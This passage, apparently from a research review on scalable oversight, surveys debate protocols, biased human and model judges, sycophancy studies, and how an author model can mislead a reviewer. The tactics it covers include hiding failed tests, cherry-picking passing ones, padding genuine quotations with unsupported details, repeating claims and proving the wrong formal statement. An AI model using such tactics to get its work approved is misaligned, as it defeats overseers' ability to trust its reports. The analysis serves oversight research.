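Brown-Cohen and colleagues change what each side has to do. The critic no longer looks for the false step. It becomes an *estimator*, which gives a probability that each of the author's subclaims is true. The author must then pick a subclaim and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues there. If neither side can tell which subclaim is false, the estimator can give many of them low probabilities, and the author can't reliably show that any particular one is wrong. An author that hides a mistake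 so well that it can't find the mistake itself therefore loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average with not much more computing power than the author. (A revision in July 2026 corrected an error in the main theorem.)

Some sound arguments also lose under this method. An honest author is sure to win only if its argument is *stable*, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't overturn the conclusion. If no stable argument exists, the method doesn't result in approval, because it can't distinguish true fragile arguments from false ones.

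*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) improves on this with a simpler method. The critic may either win the debate by showing that the author's argument is too fragile, or choose a subclaim to pursue. Suppose the author says that a modelling assumption is justified because most of the 99 relevant papers support it, and lists 66 that do. If the conclusion is false, at most 49 papers support the assumption, so at least 17 of the 66 are misreported. A critic that checks one of the 66 at random has about a one in four chance of finding a misreported paper, and checking 11 finds one more than 95% of the time. If the author lists only 50 papers, a single false entry would overturn the majority, and the critic might have to check all 50 to find it. Under Li and colleagues' rules, the author would lose because this argument is too fragile.

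The guarantee is also stronger than that of Brown-Cohen and colleagues. It holds for each individual question instead of on average, and honesty is the best strategy for both sides whatever the other does. But the number of debates needed rises quickly with depth. If each subclaim needs its own supporting argument, and the critic has a one in four chance at every level, its chance over three levels is 1 in 64 per debate, and catching a false claim with 95% probability would take about 190 debates. That is still far fewer than the roughly 970,000 subclaims in a full tree with 99 branches at each level. Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgment as a black box that it can only query.

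The stability condition is hard to meet in software. If a patch is safe only when all 40 functions that call it shorten the file name, a single exception makes it unsafe, and the argument is as fragile as one resting on 50 papers out of 99. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest overlapping tests for code, so that the argument doesn't depend on any single test. The patch's author could also add a length check to the new code, so that its safety no longer depends on the callers.

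Elasky and colleagues say that this problem doesn't directly apply to their debates, which are structured differently. Their critic can say that an answer is wrong without having to win a long chain of subclaims. But the reviewer then has to decide how much to trust the critic.

### Biased judges, and juries as a remedy

Both theoretical results assume that the judge answers the last, narrow question correctly. If a judge makes occasional random mistakes, it could be asked again or outvoted by other judges, but debaters can exploit a consistent bias.

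Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested 369 people for such biases. Each person read a debate about a detective story in which one model accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to be longer, to use professional jargon, to include logical fallacies, or to exploit people's tendency to cling to what they hear first. The rewritten side was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Overall, the rewriting moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points, with a plausible range of about 3 to 14. The effects of the individual changes ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant by itself.

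Liu and colleagues kept only the rewritten debates that changed at least one AI judge's verdict, so the 8.6 points may overstate the effect of ordinary rhetoric. On the other hand, nobody had trained these debaters to win. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that the framing of even truthful evidence can steer a judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), critics learned during training to win by writing at length, until the researchers imposed a word limit.

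People were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. The stories may explain this difference better than the order does, because the truthful side always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two, which may have been harder. Only 30% of the participants correctly identified which side used the biased style. They chose that side 48% of the time, while everyone else chose it 63% of the time. People who mentioned physical evidence when explaining their verdict were right 77% of the time, and the others 46%. Liu and colleagues suggest checklists that make judges consider the evidence, the logic and the replies to objections before deciding, but they haven't tested whether these help.

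Another proposed remedy is a jury, and Carro and colleagues tested several kinds. When small groups of people read a debate and then voted, with votes weighted by confidence, their accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result for people in the study. Group discussion added nothing to what people had gained from reading the debate.

Voting by panels of AI judges produced no significant improvement, and seven judges did no better than three. When panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Members in the minority tended to give way to the majority. In panels that didn't have to agree, they gave way more often when they were right (26%) than when they were wrong (18%).

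A jury helps only if its members make different mistakes, and copies of one model mostly make the same ones. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimates how strongly errors correlate across repeated judgments by the same model, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. On one benchmark, the correlation was 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax models. By the usual formula for correlated samples, seven Qwen3 votes are worth about one independent vote, and seven MiniMax votes about 1.4. Mixing model families didn't make the errors independent, at least when all the judges had the same prompt.

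In Carro and colleagues' study, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in mixed panels of seven judges drawn from five models, while panels made up only of Claude Sonnet 4 showed no gain. The researchers also gave the judges in the mixed panels different demographic personas, so the improvement may have come from the personas, the different models, or both.

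## How far models move on argument and how far on data

The admission rules described so far all have drawbacks. A reviewer that gave argument and data the right weight could read everything the author wrote and avoid these drawbacks. Recent experiments suggest that current models don't reliably get this weighting right. But they go wrong in different ways, and many of the studies can't distinguish one kind of mistake from another.

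### Updates on data go the right way, but too far

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tests models using published biology data. Each case starts with a hypothesis, for example that a certain drug makes a certain gene more active in one line of cancer cells. A real experiment has tested the hypothesis, but the model doesn't see the result. It sees up to 16 related findings, one at a time, such as what a similar drug did to the same gene. At each step, it gives the probability that the experiment supported the hypothesis. The experiment did so in half the cases.

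On average, every model raised its probability after supporting findings, lowered it after refuting ones and changed it little after inconclusive ones. To judge the size of these updates, Igoe and colleagues compared them with how the hypotheses turned out. Suppose a finding takes a model from 50% to 91%, which multiplies its odds by ten. If that is the right size, hypotheses that get such an update should have ten times the odds of being supported as hypotheses that started from the same probability and got almost no update. The *calibration slope* β relates the two changes on a logarithmic scale:

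$$\log(\text{change in actual odds}) \approx \beta \times \log(\text{change in stated odds})$$

A slope of 1 means that the updates are the right size on average. Below 1 they are too large, and above 1 too small. (The β in Grether's model runs the other way.)

Every model had a slope below 1. The lowest was 0.13, for the open model Qwen3 when it answered without reasoning first. Its updates, measured in log-odds, were about eight times as large as the outcomes justified. When it moved from 50% to 91%, for example, it should have moved to about 57%. A version of Qwen3 that the researchers had trained with a reward for accurate probabilities had a slope of 0.89. The slopes for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were between 0.13 and 0.89.

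These slopes probably overstate the overreaction. A model asked to write out a probability gives a slightly different one each time, and the method counts that noise as an update. The researchers also left out steps where the stated probability didn't change, which were 68% of the steps for the best-calibrated model.

Many large single updates cancel out, so the total movement can be small. After all 16 findings, Opus 5 had moved its odds towards the truth by a factor of only about 1.4 on average, the least of any model. Untrained Qwen3 moved the most, by a factor of 2.7, yet made the least accurate forecasts. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were fairly good at ranking supported hypotheses above unsupported ones, but their stated probabilities scored worse than a constant forecast of 50%.

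If reviewers of code or facts behave the same way, withholding the author's prose from them won't be enough, because they would still overreact to the evidence they see. Pavlíček and colleagues' fact-checker limits that risk by having code combine the findings into a verdict.

### The order of the evidence

A Bayesian who has seen all the evidence reaches the same conclusion whatever order it came in. Cheng and colleagues used their Old Bailey trials to test whether models do the same. A model playing the court received the evidence in three rounds, either with the items most favourable to conviction first or in the reverse order. The larger models came fairly close to Bayesian updating without being told to, and their probabilities correlated moderately with calculated ones. But all the models convicted more often when the evidence most favourable to conviction came first, even when the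 researchers told them to update as Bayesians.

After the first round, GPT-5 convicted in 87% of trials under the prosecution's order and 22% under the defence's. The two courts had heard different evidence by then, so this gap doesn't by itself show bias. Only a gap that remains after the last round is an order effect. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models depend on order, and compare them to people who discount weak later evidence when it contradicts a strong first impression.

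Igoe and colleagues also found that models prefer early evidence. In the trained model that made the most accurate forecasts, this preference amounted to a factor of about 1.26 in the odds, and letting a model reason before answering reduced it. The effect is small compared with the overreaction, but a model that writes the summary its reviewer reads first benefits from it automatically.

### Model judges and the better advocate

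Argument is harder to study than data because nobody can say how far a good argument ought to move a judge. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, avoided this problem by studying how much it matters who argues. They took 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed. Four models wrote arguments for both sides. Twenty model set-ups then acted as judges. Each read the facts and one argument per side, always from two different advocates.

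Each advocate argued a randomly chosen side, so each would win about half the time if the quality of argument made no difference. *Persuadability* is how far an advocate's win rate is from one half. It averaged between 0.08 and 0.20 depending on the judge, so the better advocate typically won 58% to 70% of the time. In the most unequal pair, the better advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

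Suttle and Lillis argue that a judge has to be open to persuasion, since a hearing before someone who can't be moved isn't fair. But a judge who always sides with the more skilful advocate is just as bad. Cases that divided real judges have no agreed right answer, so the score can't show whether a particular judge was persuaded for good reasons.

A judge can score low on persuadability because it judges independently or because it can't tell the arguments apart. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning scored lowest, seemingly for the second reason. It changed its verdict 58% of the time when the researchers swapped the order of the two sides, and 82% of the time when they showed it a single argument against the verdict it had reached alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its verdict in only 11% of the swaps, and that may just be run-to-run variation, because it also gave its less common verdict 8% to 11%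 of the time when it read no arguments.

The researchers made several attempts to separate the content of an argument from its form:

- They gave some advocates a summary of what the lawyers in the real case had argued. An advocate with the summary beat the same model without it in all eight match-ups, but it won only 51% to 68% of the time, and just one result was statistically significant.
- They compared countries, on the assumption that models know American law better than Irish law and can judge its content better. Judges were more persuadable on the American cases in 34 of 40 comparisons, though the differences between countries were significant in only 13.
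- They had two law graduates compare 180 pairs of arguments. The graduates agreed on just 100. Both rated GPT-5.1 the best advocate, as the model judges did, but neither put GPT-4o last, where the model judges consistently put it.

So content probably explains part of the effect. The third result suggests that the model judges also responded to something the graduates didn't value, but the experiments can't show how much of the effect that explains.

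### The same replies, judged by people and by models

*Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) took 3,016 pairs of replies from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes it. In each pair, one reply had changed the poster's view and the other hadn't. Eight models then played the poster and labeled each reply by whether it would change their view.

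The models agreed with the posters only slightly more than chance would predict, scoring between 0.08 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. All eight had similar overall error rates, from 41% to 46% of the replies, but they made different kinds of errors. GLM-4.7 rejected about 62% of the replies that had persuaded the poster, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 75% of those that had not.

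The posters and the models both favoured longer replies and replies with links. The posters responded better to replies that brought in new vocabulary, whereas the models preferred replies that stayed close to the original post. The models also gave less weight than the posters to emotional appeals and more to signs of credibility. When Chen and colleagues asked the models to predict the poster's reaction as outside observers, every model became harder to persuade, so the wording of a reviewer's role can change how hard the reviewer is to persuade.

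None of this shows that the models judged badly, since a reply can change someone's mind without being correct. The cues are the worrying part for a reviewer, because an author can easily add length and links to a defence of bad work.

### Giving way without new evidence

The simplest way to test whether a model changes its answer on mere assertion is to contradict it without giving a reason or evidence. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave four recent models multiple-choice questions along with a statement backing a particular answer, and varied who made the statement. In one comparison, the statement backed a wrong answer on the half of the questions the model had first answered correctly, and the right answer on the half it had got wrong.

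| Model | Adopted the user's answer | Adopted an apparently trustworthy source's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

Opus 5 ignored the trustworthy source nearly three times in four, including on questions where it was wrong and the source was right. It would still look far better than Sonnet 5 on a test of *sycophancy*, the tendency to go along with a user's mistaken beliefs. Instructions not to be sycophantic made models less willing to follow good sources as well as the user, and the two drops were closely correlated.

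Shapira and colleagues conclude that models treat almost anything in the prompt as evidence and give a bare assertion too much weight. Wanting to please the user doesn't seem to be the main reason the models gave way, since they did so about as often when the researchers told them that only a private grader would see the answer. The same pattern appeared when the model had committed to a correct answer before the challenge.

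Suttle and Lillis got a more mixed result. They gave each judge an argument against the verdict it had reached alone. In one version, the judge read only the case and the argument. In the other, it also saw its own earlier verdict, with the argument presented as the user's reply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched 11% to 18% of the time in the first version and 55% to 66% in the second. The argument was no better in the second version, so most of the switching there came from having a user disagree. GPT-5.1 switched less often when it saw its earlier verdict, 6% to 11% of the time instead of 17% to 19%.

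More models change their positions when the pressure lasts longer. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026), researchers steered models through branching conversations designed to draw them into contradictions. In the autumn 2025 experiments, every model eventually gave up, or at least suspended judgment on, claims it had first defended firmly and with evidence. The study also describes models that resist social pressure better and answer objections skilfully.

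A model can sound as if it is giving way without changing its answer. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a model says the Berlin Wall fell in 1989, is told that this doesn't seem correct, apologises for the error and then repeats the same date. Only a measure based on tone would count this as giving way. A model may also decline to answer rather than adopt the other view. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), when the evidence was neutral, a user's insistence on a claim raised the share of questions that gpt-oss declined to answer by 41 percentage points. The insistent message also asked the model to confirm the claim, so that request may explain the rise just as well as the insistence does.

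### What makes a source convincing

In Shapira and colleagues' study, models gave less weight to the user's word than to that of an expert or a reference work, and they followed a source more often the more accurate its stated record was, which is sensible. Models also gave a lot of weight to an answer returned by a lookup tool, but most gave nearly as much to a user who only said that the tool had returned it. This is a problem for a reviewer, which might by analogy give an author's statement that the tests pass almost as much weight as a test run.

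*Hearsay or Fact?* (Jhang, 2026) measured the same difference in probabilities. Each of 15 model set-ups judged how likely a statement was, then received one sentence that strengthened or weakened it. The sentence moved their estimates by 16 to 29 percentage points in the right direction. When the prompt introduced the sentence with "someone said" rather than as something the model had learned, the estimates of 13 of the 15 moved less, but only by 2 to 9 points. Jhang does not say how large this reduction should be, but it looks small for an anonymous remark.

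Models find a claim more credible when it comes with statistics, even impossible ones. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) showed six models a workplace conversation in which four sources disagreed about a figure, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source gave its figure alone, with a plausible method, or with both the method and statistics. Some of the statistics were impossible, such as a margin of error dozens of times too narrow for a survey of 2,400 customers.

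Most of the persuasive effect came from describing a plausible method, which is reasonable enough. Valid statistics added to the effect, and impossible ones added about 74% as much. Yet when the models reviewed the narrow margin on its own, they almost always spotted the problem, though they rarely spotted a subtler one in a marketing example. In the conversation, the five models whose reasoning the researchers could read questioned the margin 12% to 29% of the time, and even then they often endorsed the source.

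Pradhan and Goley also told the models to check the statistics, and conclude that this only produced general distrust. Sonnet 4.5's results fit that conclusion. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the source) to 1 (adopting its figure), the instruction lowered Sonnet 4.5's reliance on the source by 0.15 when the statistics were impossible and by 0.17 when they were valid. But it lowered Opus 4.5's reliance by 0.24 when they were impossible and by 0.05 when they were valid, so its effect on that model was fairly selective.

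A model can also recognise which source is more reliable and still not use that information. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave a model contradictory reports from two observers and told it how often each had been right before. They then swapped the two track records to see whether the model's choice would switch too.

| Model | Identified the more reliable source | Shift in choice when the records changed places | Correct once a trusted record settled the question |
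|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100 points | 100% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88 points | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33 points | 96.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6 points | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0 points | 100% |

GPT-5.4 did respond when the researchers varied whether reports came from independent evidence. Its choices shifted by 70 points, while GPT-6 Sol's barely changed. The last column shows that although the 13 models weighed sources very differently, all but the two smallest gave the right answer once trusted evidence was available. This is the most encouraging result in this literature for anyone who wants to admit only checked evidence. However, the test was easy because the trusted record settled the question outright, whereas a single passed test doesn't settle whether a patch is correct.

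Jhang reports that in *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), models trusted institutions over individuals and social media, but this preference reversed when the less credible source's claim appeared several times. A model under review can easily repeat its claims, which could sway the reviewer in the same way.

### Three failures that look alike

A reviewer can misjudge what the author tells it in at least three ways, and each calls for a different remedy.

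| Failure | In the patch example | What an experiment must know |
|---|---|---|
| Moving on mere assertion | The author repeats that the patch is safe, and the reviewer becomes more confident | How often such assertions accompany sound work |
| Moving too far on real evidence | A passed test takes the reviewer from 80% to 99.9%, when 97% would be right | How strong the evidence is |
| Refusing to move on a sound argument | The author points out that one test uses a 10,000-character file name, and the reviewer doesn't look | That the argument is sound and the reviewer could follow it |

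Most of these studies count how often a model changes its answer, which mixes all three. Opus 5's low rate in Shapira and colleagues' comparison might reflect resistance to assertion or a failure to learn. GLM-4.7's rejections on the Reddit replies might be stubbornness or sound judgment. Igoe and colleagues' slope isolates the second failure because it compares updates with outcomes, but they gave their models no arguments to read.

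Giving way to social pressure can even offset a model's failure to move far enough on evidence. *BASIL* (2025) compares a model's stated probability with the Bayesian answer, both with and without social pressure from a user. Giving way to the pressure increased the error when a model had already moved too far, but nearly always reduced it when the model had moved too little, because the pressure happened to push it towards the right answer. Training a model of the second kind to resist pressure would make it less accurate.

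A reviewer's stubbornness can be measured without knowing the right answers. *Martingale Score* (2025) relies on the fact that a Bayesian's next update is unpredictable. If a reviewer is 70% confident that a patch is sound, further reading should sometimes raise that figure and sometimes lower it, and the changes should average out to zero. If its confidence regularly drifts up from 70% and down from 30%, it is using whatever it reads to confirm its first leaning, which the paper calls *belief entrenchment*. This would be worth measuring in any reviewer that reads an author's summary before the work itself.

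### Matched doses of argument and data

One experiment could settle most of this. It would take several hundred patches already known to be sound or unsound and ask the same reviewer for a probability before and after showing it one of the following:

1. a bare assertion that the patch is safe;
2. an argument that points to a fact in the code, which the reviewer can look up;
3. an argument of the same length and style with a false step in it;
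4. the result of a test that the reviewer runs;
5. the author's report of that result.

The arguments and tests being compared have to be equally strong evidence. Writers would produce arguments for both sound and unsound patches, and the researchers would calculate the likelihood ratio of each kind of argument, as they would for a test. They could then pick arguments and tests with the same ratio, say 4, so that either should raise a reviewer's confidence that a patch is sound from 80% to about 94%. Fitting separate calibration slopes for arguments and tests would show whether the reviewer overreacts to one more than the other.

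If the reviewer moved too far on arguments and about right on tests, excluding the author's prose would probably do more good than harm. If it moved too far on both, that would be a reason not to let it weigh the evidence. If it ignored sound arguments, withholding them would do very little harm. If both slopes were close to 1, and the bare assertion had no more effect than it should, there would be little reason to have an admission rule.

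None of the studies described here does this. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) comes close in one respect, because it compares a record of observations, a summary of the same counts, and a bare statement of the rate. Take a coin with an unknown chance of landing heads. Suppose an observer's starting belief is worth $w_0$ tosses, of which $\alpha_0$ were heads. The observer then sees $n$ tosses with a share π of heads, and later $m$ more with a share κ. The Bayesian estimate of the chance of heads is

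$$\frac{\alpha_0 + n\pi + m\kappa}{w_0 + n + m}$$

An observer whose starting belief about a coin is worth two tosses, one of them heads, will estimate a 68% chance of heads after seeing 20 tosses with 70% heads. Another 20 tosses, half of them heads, lower the estimate to 60%. A summary of the counts should have the same effect as the tosses themselves. But an observer who is only told that the chance is 70%, and takes this as certain, will stay at 70% whatever the later tosses show. An observer who treats the statement as worth only five tosses will be at 54% after the second 20 tosses. How far the later tosses move the estimate therefore shows how much weight the observer gave the statement, measured in tosses.

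The coin example covers assertion and data, but a stated rate isn't an argument, and nobody in the example is trying to get work approved. Shapira and colleagues compared assertions with tool results without establishing how far either should have moved the model. Elasky and colleagues measured how an author's defence affected a reviewer's accuracy, but not how far it moved the reviewer's confidence. The easiest way to run the missing experiment may be to extend Igoe and colleagues' test, which already has the data and a known outcome for every hypothesis. Someone would need to add written arguments for and against each hypothesis and measure how often the good arguments are right.

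## How checked evidence can still mislead

A reviewer that counts only checked evidence can still approve bad work from an author that never lies, even though this rule may keep the reviewer from giving too much weight to confident prose.

In the patch example, the author's evidence could be genuine and pass its check but still mislead the reviewer. The author might select its evidence by running ten tests and submitting only the three that passed. It might offer evidence that doesn't support the whole claim. For example, quoting the line that cuts names to 255 characters doesn't show whether other functions call the new code. Or it might prove a slightly different claim, such as a formal proof that every name reaching the new code has at most 255 characters, when the code reserves space for 255 bytes and one character can take up to four bytes.

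### What silence reveals

The main result of economists' theory of sellers who can withhold facts but can't lie about them is reassuring, because it shows that these sellers do best to disclose everything. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains this with a box that holds between zero and 100 apples. The buyer can count the apples after the sale, so a false label is useless. If the seller promises at least six apples, the buyer concludes that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised at least seven and charged more. If there is no label, the buyer assumes the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to state the exact number.

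In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) gets the same result for a salesman with several pieces of data about a product. The buyer assumes that anything the salesman withholds is unfavourable, so the salesman discloses everything. A reviewer in the buyer's position could treat every missing test result as a failure, so it wouldn't need to hunt for omissions.

The result depends on the buyer knowing what the seller has information about. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom points out that the buyer must be able to verify each reported fact and also the statement "I have reported everything I know".

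Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asks why managers often withhold earnings forecasts that would move the share price without affecting the firm's earnings. One explanation is that investors can't tell whether a manager has a forecast, so a manager who withholds a bad one looks the same to them as a manager who has none.

The same thing can happen with the patch. As before, 80% of patches are sound, and 95% of sound patches and 10% of unsound ones pass the test. Suppose the author tests only half of its patches and reports passes but not failures. Out of 1,000 patches, the reviewer gets no result for 420 sound ones (400 untested and 20 that failed) and 190 unsound ones (100 untested and 90 that failed). A reviewer that gets no result should therefore be about 69% confident that the patch is sound.

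| How often the author runs the test | Probability of soundness after silence |
|---|---|
| Always | 18% |
| 90% of the time | 39% |
| 50% of the time | 69% |
| 10% of the time | 79% |

An author whose patch has failed the test can therefore raise the reviewer's confidence from 18% to 69% by not reporting the result. Even a one in ten chance that the author never ran the test is enough to double the 18%. When some authors hide failures, the reviewer also has less trust in patches from authors that really had no result.

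### Three true reports out of ten

A passed test deserves full weight when it was the only one the author could report, but less weight when the author could choose which of many tests to report.

Suppose the author runs ten tests, three pass, and it reports only those three. For simplicity, assume that each test passes 80% of sound patches and 40% of unsound ones, and that the results are independent given whether the patch is sound. A single pass then has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favor of the patch being sound. How strongly the three passes support the patch depends on how the results shown to the reviewer were chosen.

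| What the reviewer knows | Likelihood ratio | Probability of soundness |
|---|---|---|
| The author ran only these three tests | 8 | 97% |
| The author ran ten and reports three passes whenever it has them | 1.2 | 83% |
| The author ran ten and the other seven failed | 0.004 | 1.4% |

The report is the same in all three rows, and rerunning the three tests would confirm it each time. In the middle row, the reviewer learns only that at least three of the ten tests passed. That is true of nearly all sound patches but also of 83% of unsound ones.

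Milgrom covers a similar case, in which the buyer has time to look at only some of the data. The salesman reports the most favourable items, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst item reported. The buyer can learn something useful this way when the items are scores, but almost nothing when they are tests that only pass or fail, because no result can be better than a pass.

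The reviewer at least knew there were ten tests. If it doesn't know the number, the author can keep running new tests until three pass, which takes seven or eight tests on average for an unsound patch. Any patch can eventually get three passes that way, so three passes are no evidence that the patch is sound. Milgrom mentions the case where the buyer can't verify how many pieces of data exist, but doesn't analyze it. This is probably the normal case for a coding agent that can write and run tests in seconds.

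### Reviewers that ignore one side of the evidence

Full disclosure helps only if the reviewer uses the evidence disclosed. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) tested whether models return a one-sided verdict on mixed evidence when they can answer "conflicting".

The main test used 150 real-world claims that a fact-checking dataset labels as having conflicting evidence. Each model read the evidence that human annotators had collected, which included both sides. The instructions strongly favoured the right answer by listing the situations that call for "conflicting", telling the model not to reduce such a case to "refuted", and giving three worked examples. Xu also tried neutral instructions that only named and briefly explained the four possible verdicts, and a version in which the model first listed the evidence on each side.

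| Model | One-sided verdicts, full instructions | Neutral instructions | After listing the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 4 | 21% | 59% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29% | 63% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30% | 64% | 22% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48% | 63% | 39% |

Failing to notice the conflict doesn't explain most of these verdicts, at least for two of the models. In a fresh conversation, Xu asked each model only whether the evidence contained material on both sides, and required a quotation for each. GPT-5.6 Terra found both sides in 29 of the 44 claims on which it had given a one-sided verdict, and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28 of 45. On claims where the evidence really did point one way and the model had judged correctly, they reported two sides only 8% and 12% of the time. (Xu excluded the other two models because they often answered no even for claims they had themselves called conflicting.)

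The models also gave one-sided verdicts on 9% to 29% of the 35 claims with too little evidence. So they seem generally reluctant to give a verdict that takes neither side.

Listing the evidence first helped three of the four models, but new errors offset much of GPT-5.6 Terra's improvement. It gave 17 fewer one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims but wrongly called 11 more one-sided claims conflicting. In 18 of its 27 remaining one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims, it had listed evidence for the other side.

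A vote among three older models produced one-sided verdicts on 19% of the conflicting claims. In about half of these cases, two models outvoted a third that had not picked a side. Letting a single vote for "conflicting" block a one-sided verdict reduced the rate to 10%, but accuracy on the one-sided claims fell from 78% to 67%.

These rates depend heavily on the dataset's labels, which are open to dispute. One claim is that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen. The evidence refutes this for healthy people but adds a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N95 masks for long periods. The panel answered "refuted" with 96% confidence, and many careful readers would agree. When two people labelled 20 claims for Xu, there was no claim that both labelled conflicting. The comparison between a model's verdict and its own reading of the evidence is more convincing because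 it depends less on the labels.

### Real quotations that support part of a claim

Most current models quote their sources accurately. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how well those quotations support the models' claims. Fourteen models answered 222 synthetic questions from four clinical guidelines on blood pressure, cholesterol, heart disease and diabetes, and had to follow each claim with a word-for-word quotation. A program checked whether the quoted words were in the guideline, and a model then judged whether the quotations alone supported every point of the claim.

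| Model | Claims with a real quotation | Claims the quotations fully support | Fully supported after a search of the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99% | 78% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 76% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 74% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 37% | 85% |
| Kimi K3 | 98% | 33% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 57% | 25% | 39% |

All 1,065 of Opus 5's quotations were genuine, but they fully supported only slightly more than a third of its claims. With the stronger models, a reviewer who confirms that a quotation is real therefore learns almost nothing about how well it supports the claim.

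The quotations that fell short were nearly always relevant, but the claim usually contained a detail that the quotation lacked. In one answer, Opus 5 wrote that a patient should be told about taking low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy to reduce her risk of preeclampsia. The quotation mentioned the aspirin, the dose and the preeclampsia, but not the 12th week. Such additions made up 347 of Opus 5's 401 shortfalls. In another 40, the claim stated a recommendation more strongly than the source did, and in nine it extended the recommendation to more patients.

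Most of the additions were probably correct. Zhang and colleagues had a model search the guideline sections that Opus 5 had read, and it found supporting passages for 316 of the 345 claims that went beyond their quotations. This is reassuring for a doctor who wants a correct answer, but less so for a reviewer that treats a matched quotation as proof of the whole sentence. These models weren't trying to deceive anyone, but a model that was could attach a false detail to a genuine quotation, and that detail would look like the harmless additions.

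The exact percentages depend on which model judges support. The main judge found full support for 38% of Opus 5's quoted claims and 77% of GPT-5.4's, while a stricter model found it for only 30% and 64%. Two human annotators agreed with the main judge on about 90% of a sample of 70 claims. Opus 5 writes longer sentences, which are harder to support in full, but its short sentences were also fully supported less often than GPT-5.4's.

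When the researchers asked for a passage supporting *every* point of the claim, instead of a short passage, the rate of full support among quoted claims rose by about 11 percentage points on average. The share of all Opus 5's claims with full support rose from 37% to 54%, though it had varied between 37% and 43% across runs of the original instructions. An author can also raise its rate of full support by making fewer claims, which complicates any test based on that rate.

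### Proofs of the wrong statement

A formal proof establishes a claim conclusively when the claim is the formal statement itself. But people usually care about an informal claim, which someone has to translate into a formal statement. Lean's kernel, the small program that checks proofs, can't check whether the translation matches what the person meant.

With ordinary whole numbers, subtracting *m* from *n* and adding it back always gives *n*. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so 0 − 1 is 0, and adding the 1 back gives 1 instead of 0. A Lean statement that looks obviously right can therefore be false, or a true one can cover fewer cases than the reader thinks.

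In *ProofPatch*, Che, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a tool that uses the kernel to test formal statements. It looks for a counterexample, checks whether the assumptions contradict each other (which would make the statement vacuously true), and drops each assumption to see whether it was needed. They ran these checks on 1,527 statements that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful to the informal version, and compared the results with the verdicts of an AI reviewer, Qwen3.5-122B.

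| Source of the flag | Statements flagged | Flags that were right | Unfaithful statements caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample or contradictory assumptions | 47 | 96% | 5% |
| Those, plus unnecessary assumptions | 85 | 88% | 8% |
| AI reviewer | 906 | 87% | 87% |

The checked evidence was precise, but a reviewer that counted only this evidence would have accepted more than nine in ten of the unfaithful formal statements. Most of these were true and consistent but differed in meaning from the informal statement, for example because a "for every" was in the wrong place. Finding such a mistake requires comparing the two statements, and the kernel checks only the formal one.

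The AI reviewer's advantage was smaller on harder material. On graduate-level mathematics, it flagged 78 statements and was right about 40, while the broader set of checks flagged eight and was right about seven. Combining the two added very little. Putting the kernel's findings in the reviewer's prompt left its accuracy at about 84%, and using the strict findings to override the reviewer changed seven verdicts, five for the better.

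Some of the labels are wrong. Two statements marked as faithful are false when *n* is 0, and the kernel correctly flagged them. Che and colleagues also tested only one AI reviewer, so a stronger one might do better on the graduate-level statements.

### Which remedies have researchers tested?

The most direct answer to selective reporting is to require complete logs. If the reviewer can see all ten test runs, its confidence in the patch correctly drops to 1.4%. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) describes such an audit for AI systems that run experiments and write papers about them. The auditing model gets the system's paper, along with the code and log of every configuration the system tried, and checks whether the paper reports only the run with the best test score. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reruns the code to check whether a reported result follows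 from it, which would expose an invented result but not the seven missing failures.

Reading the full log also helped reviewers in the Sauron study, but most of the planted faults didn't involve selective reporting. The log also has to come from the software rather than the author. Even then, an author that can run tests elsewhere can choose which ones appear in the log.

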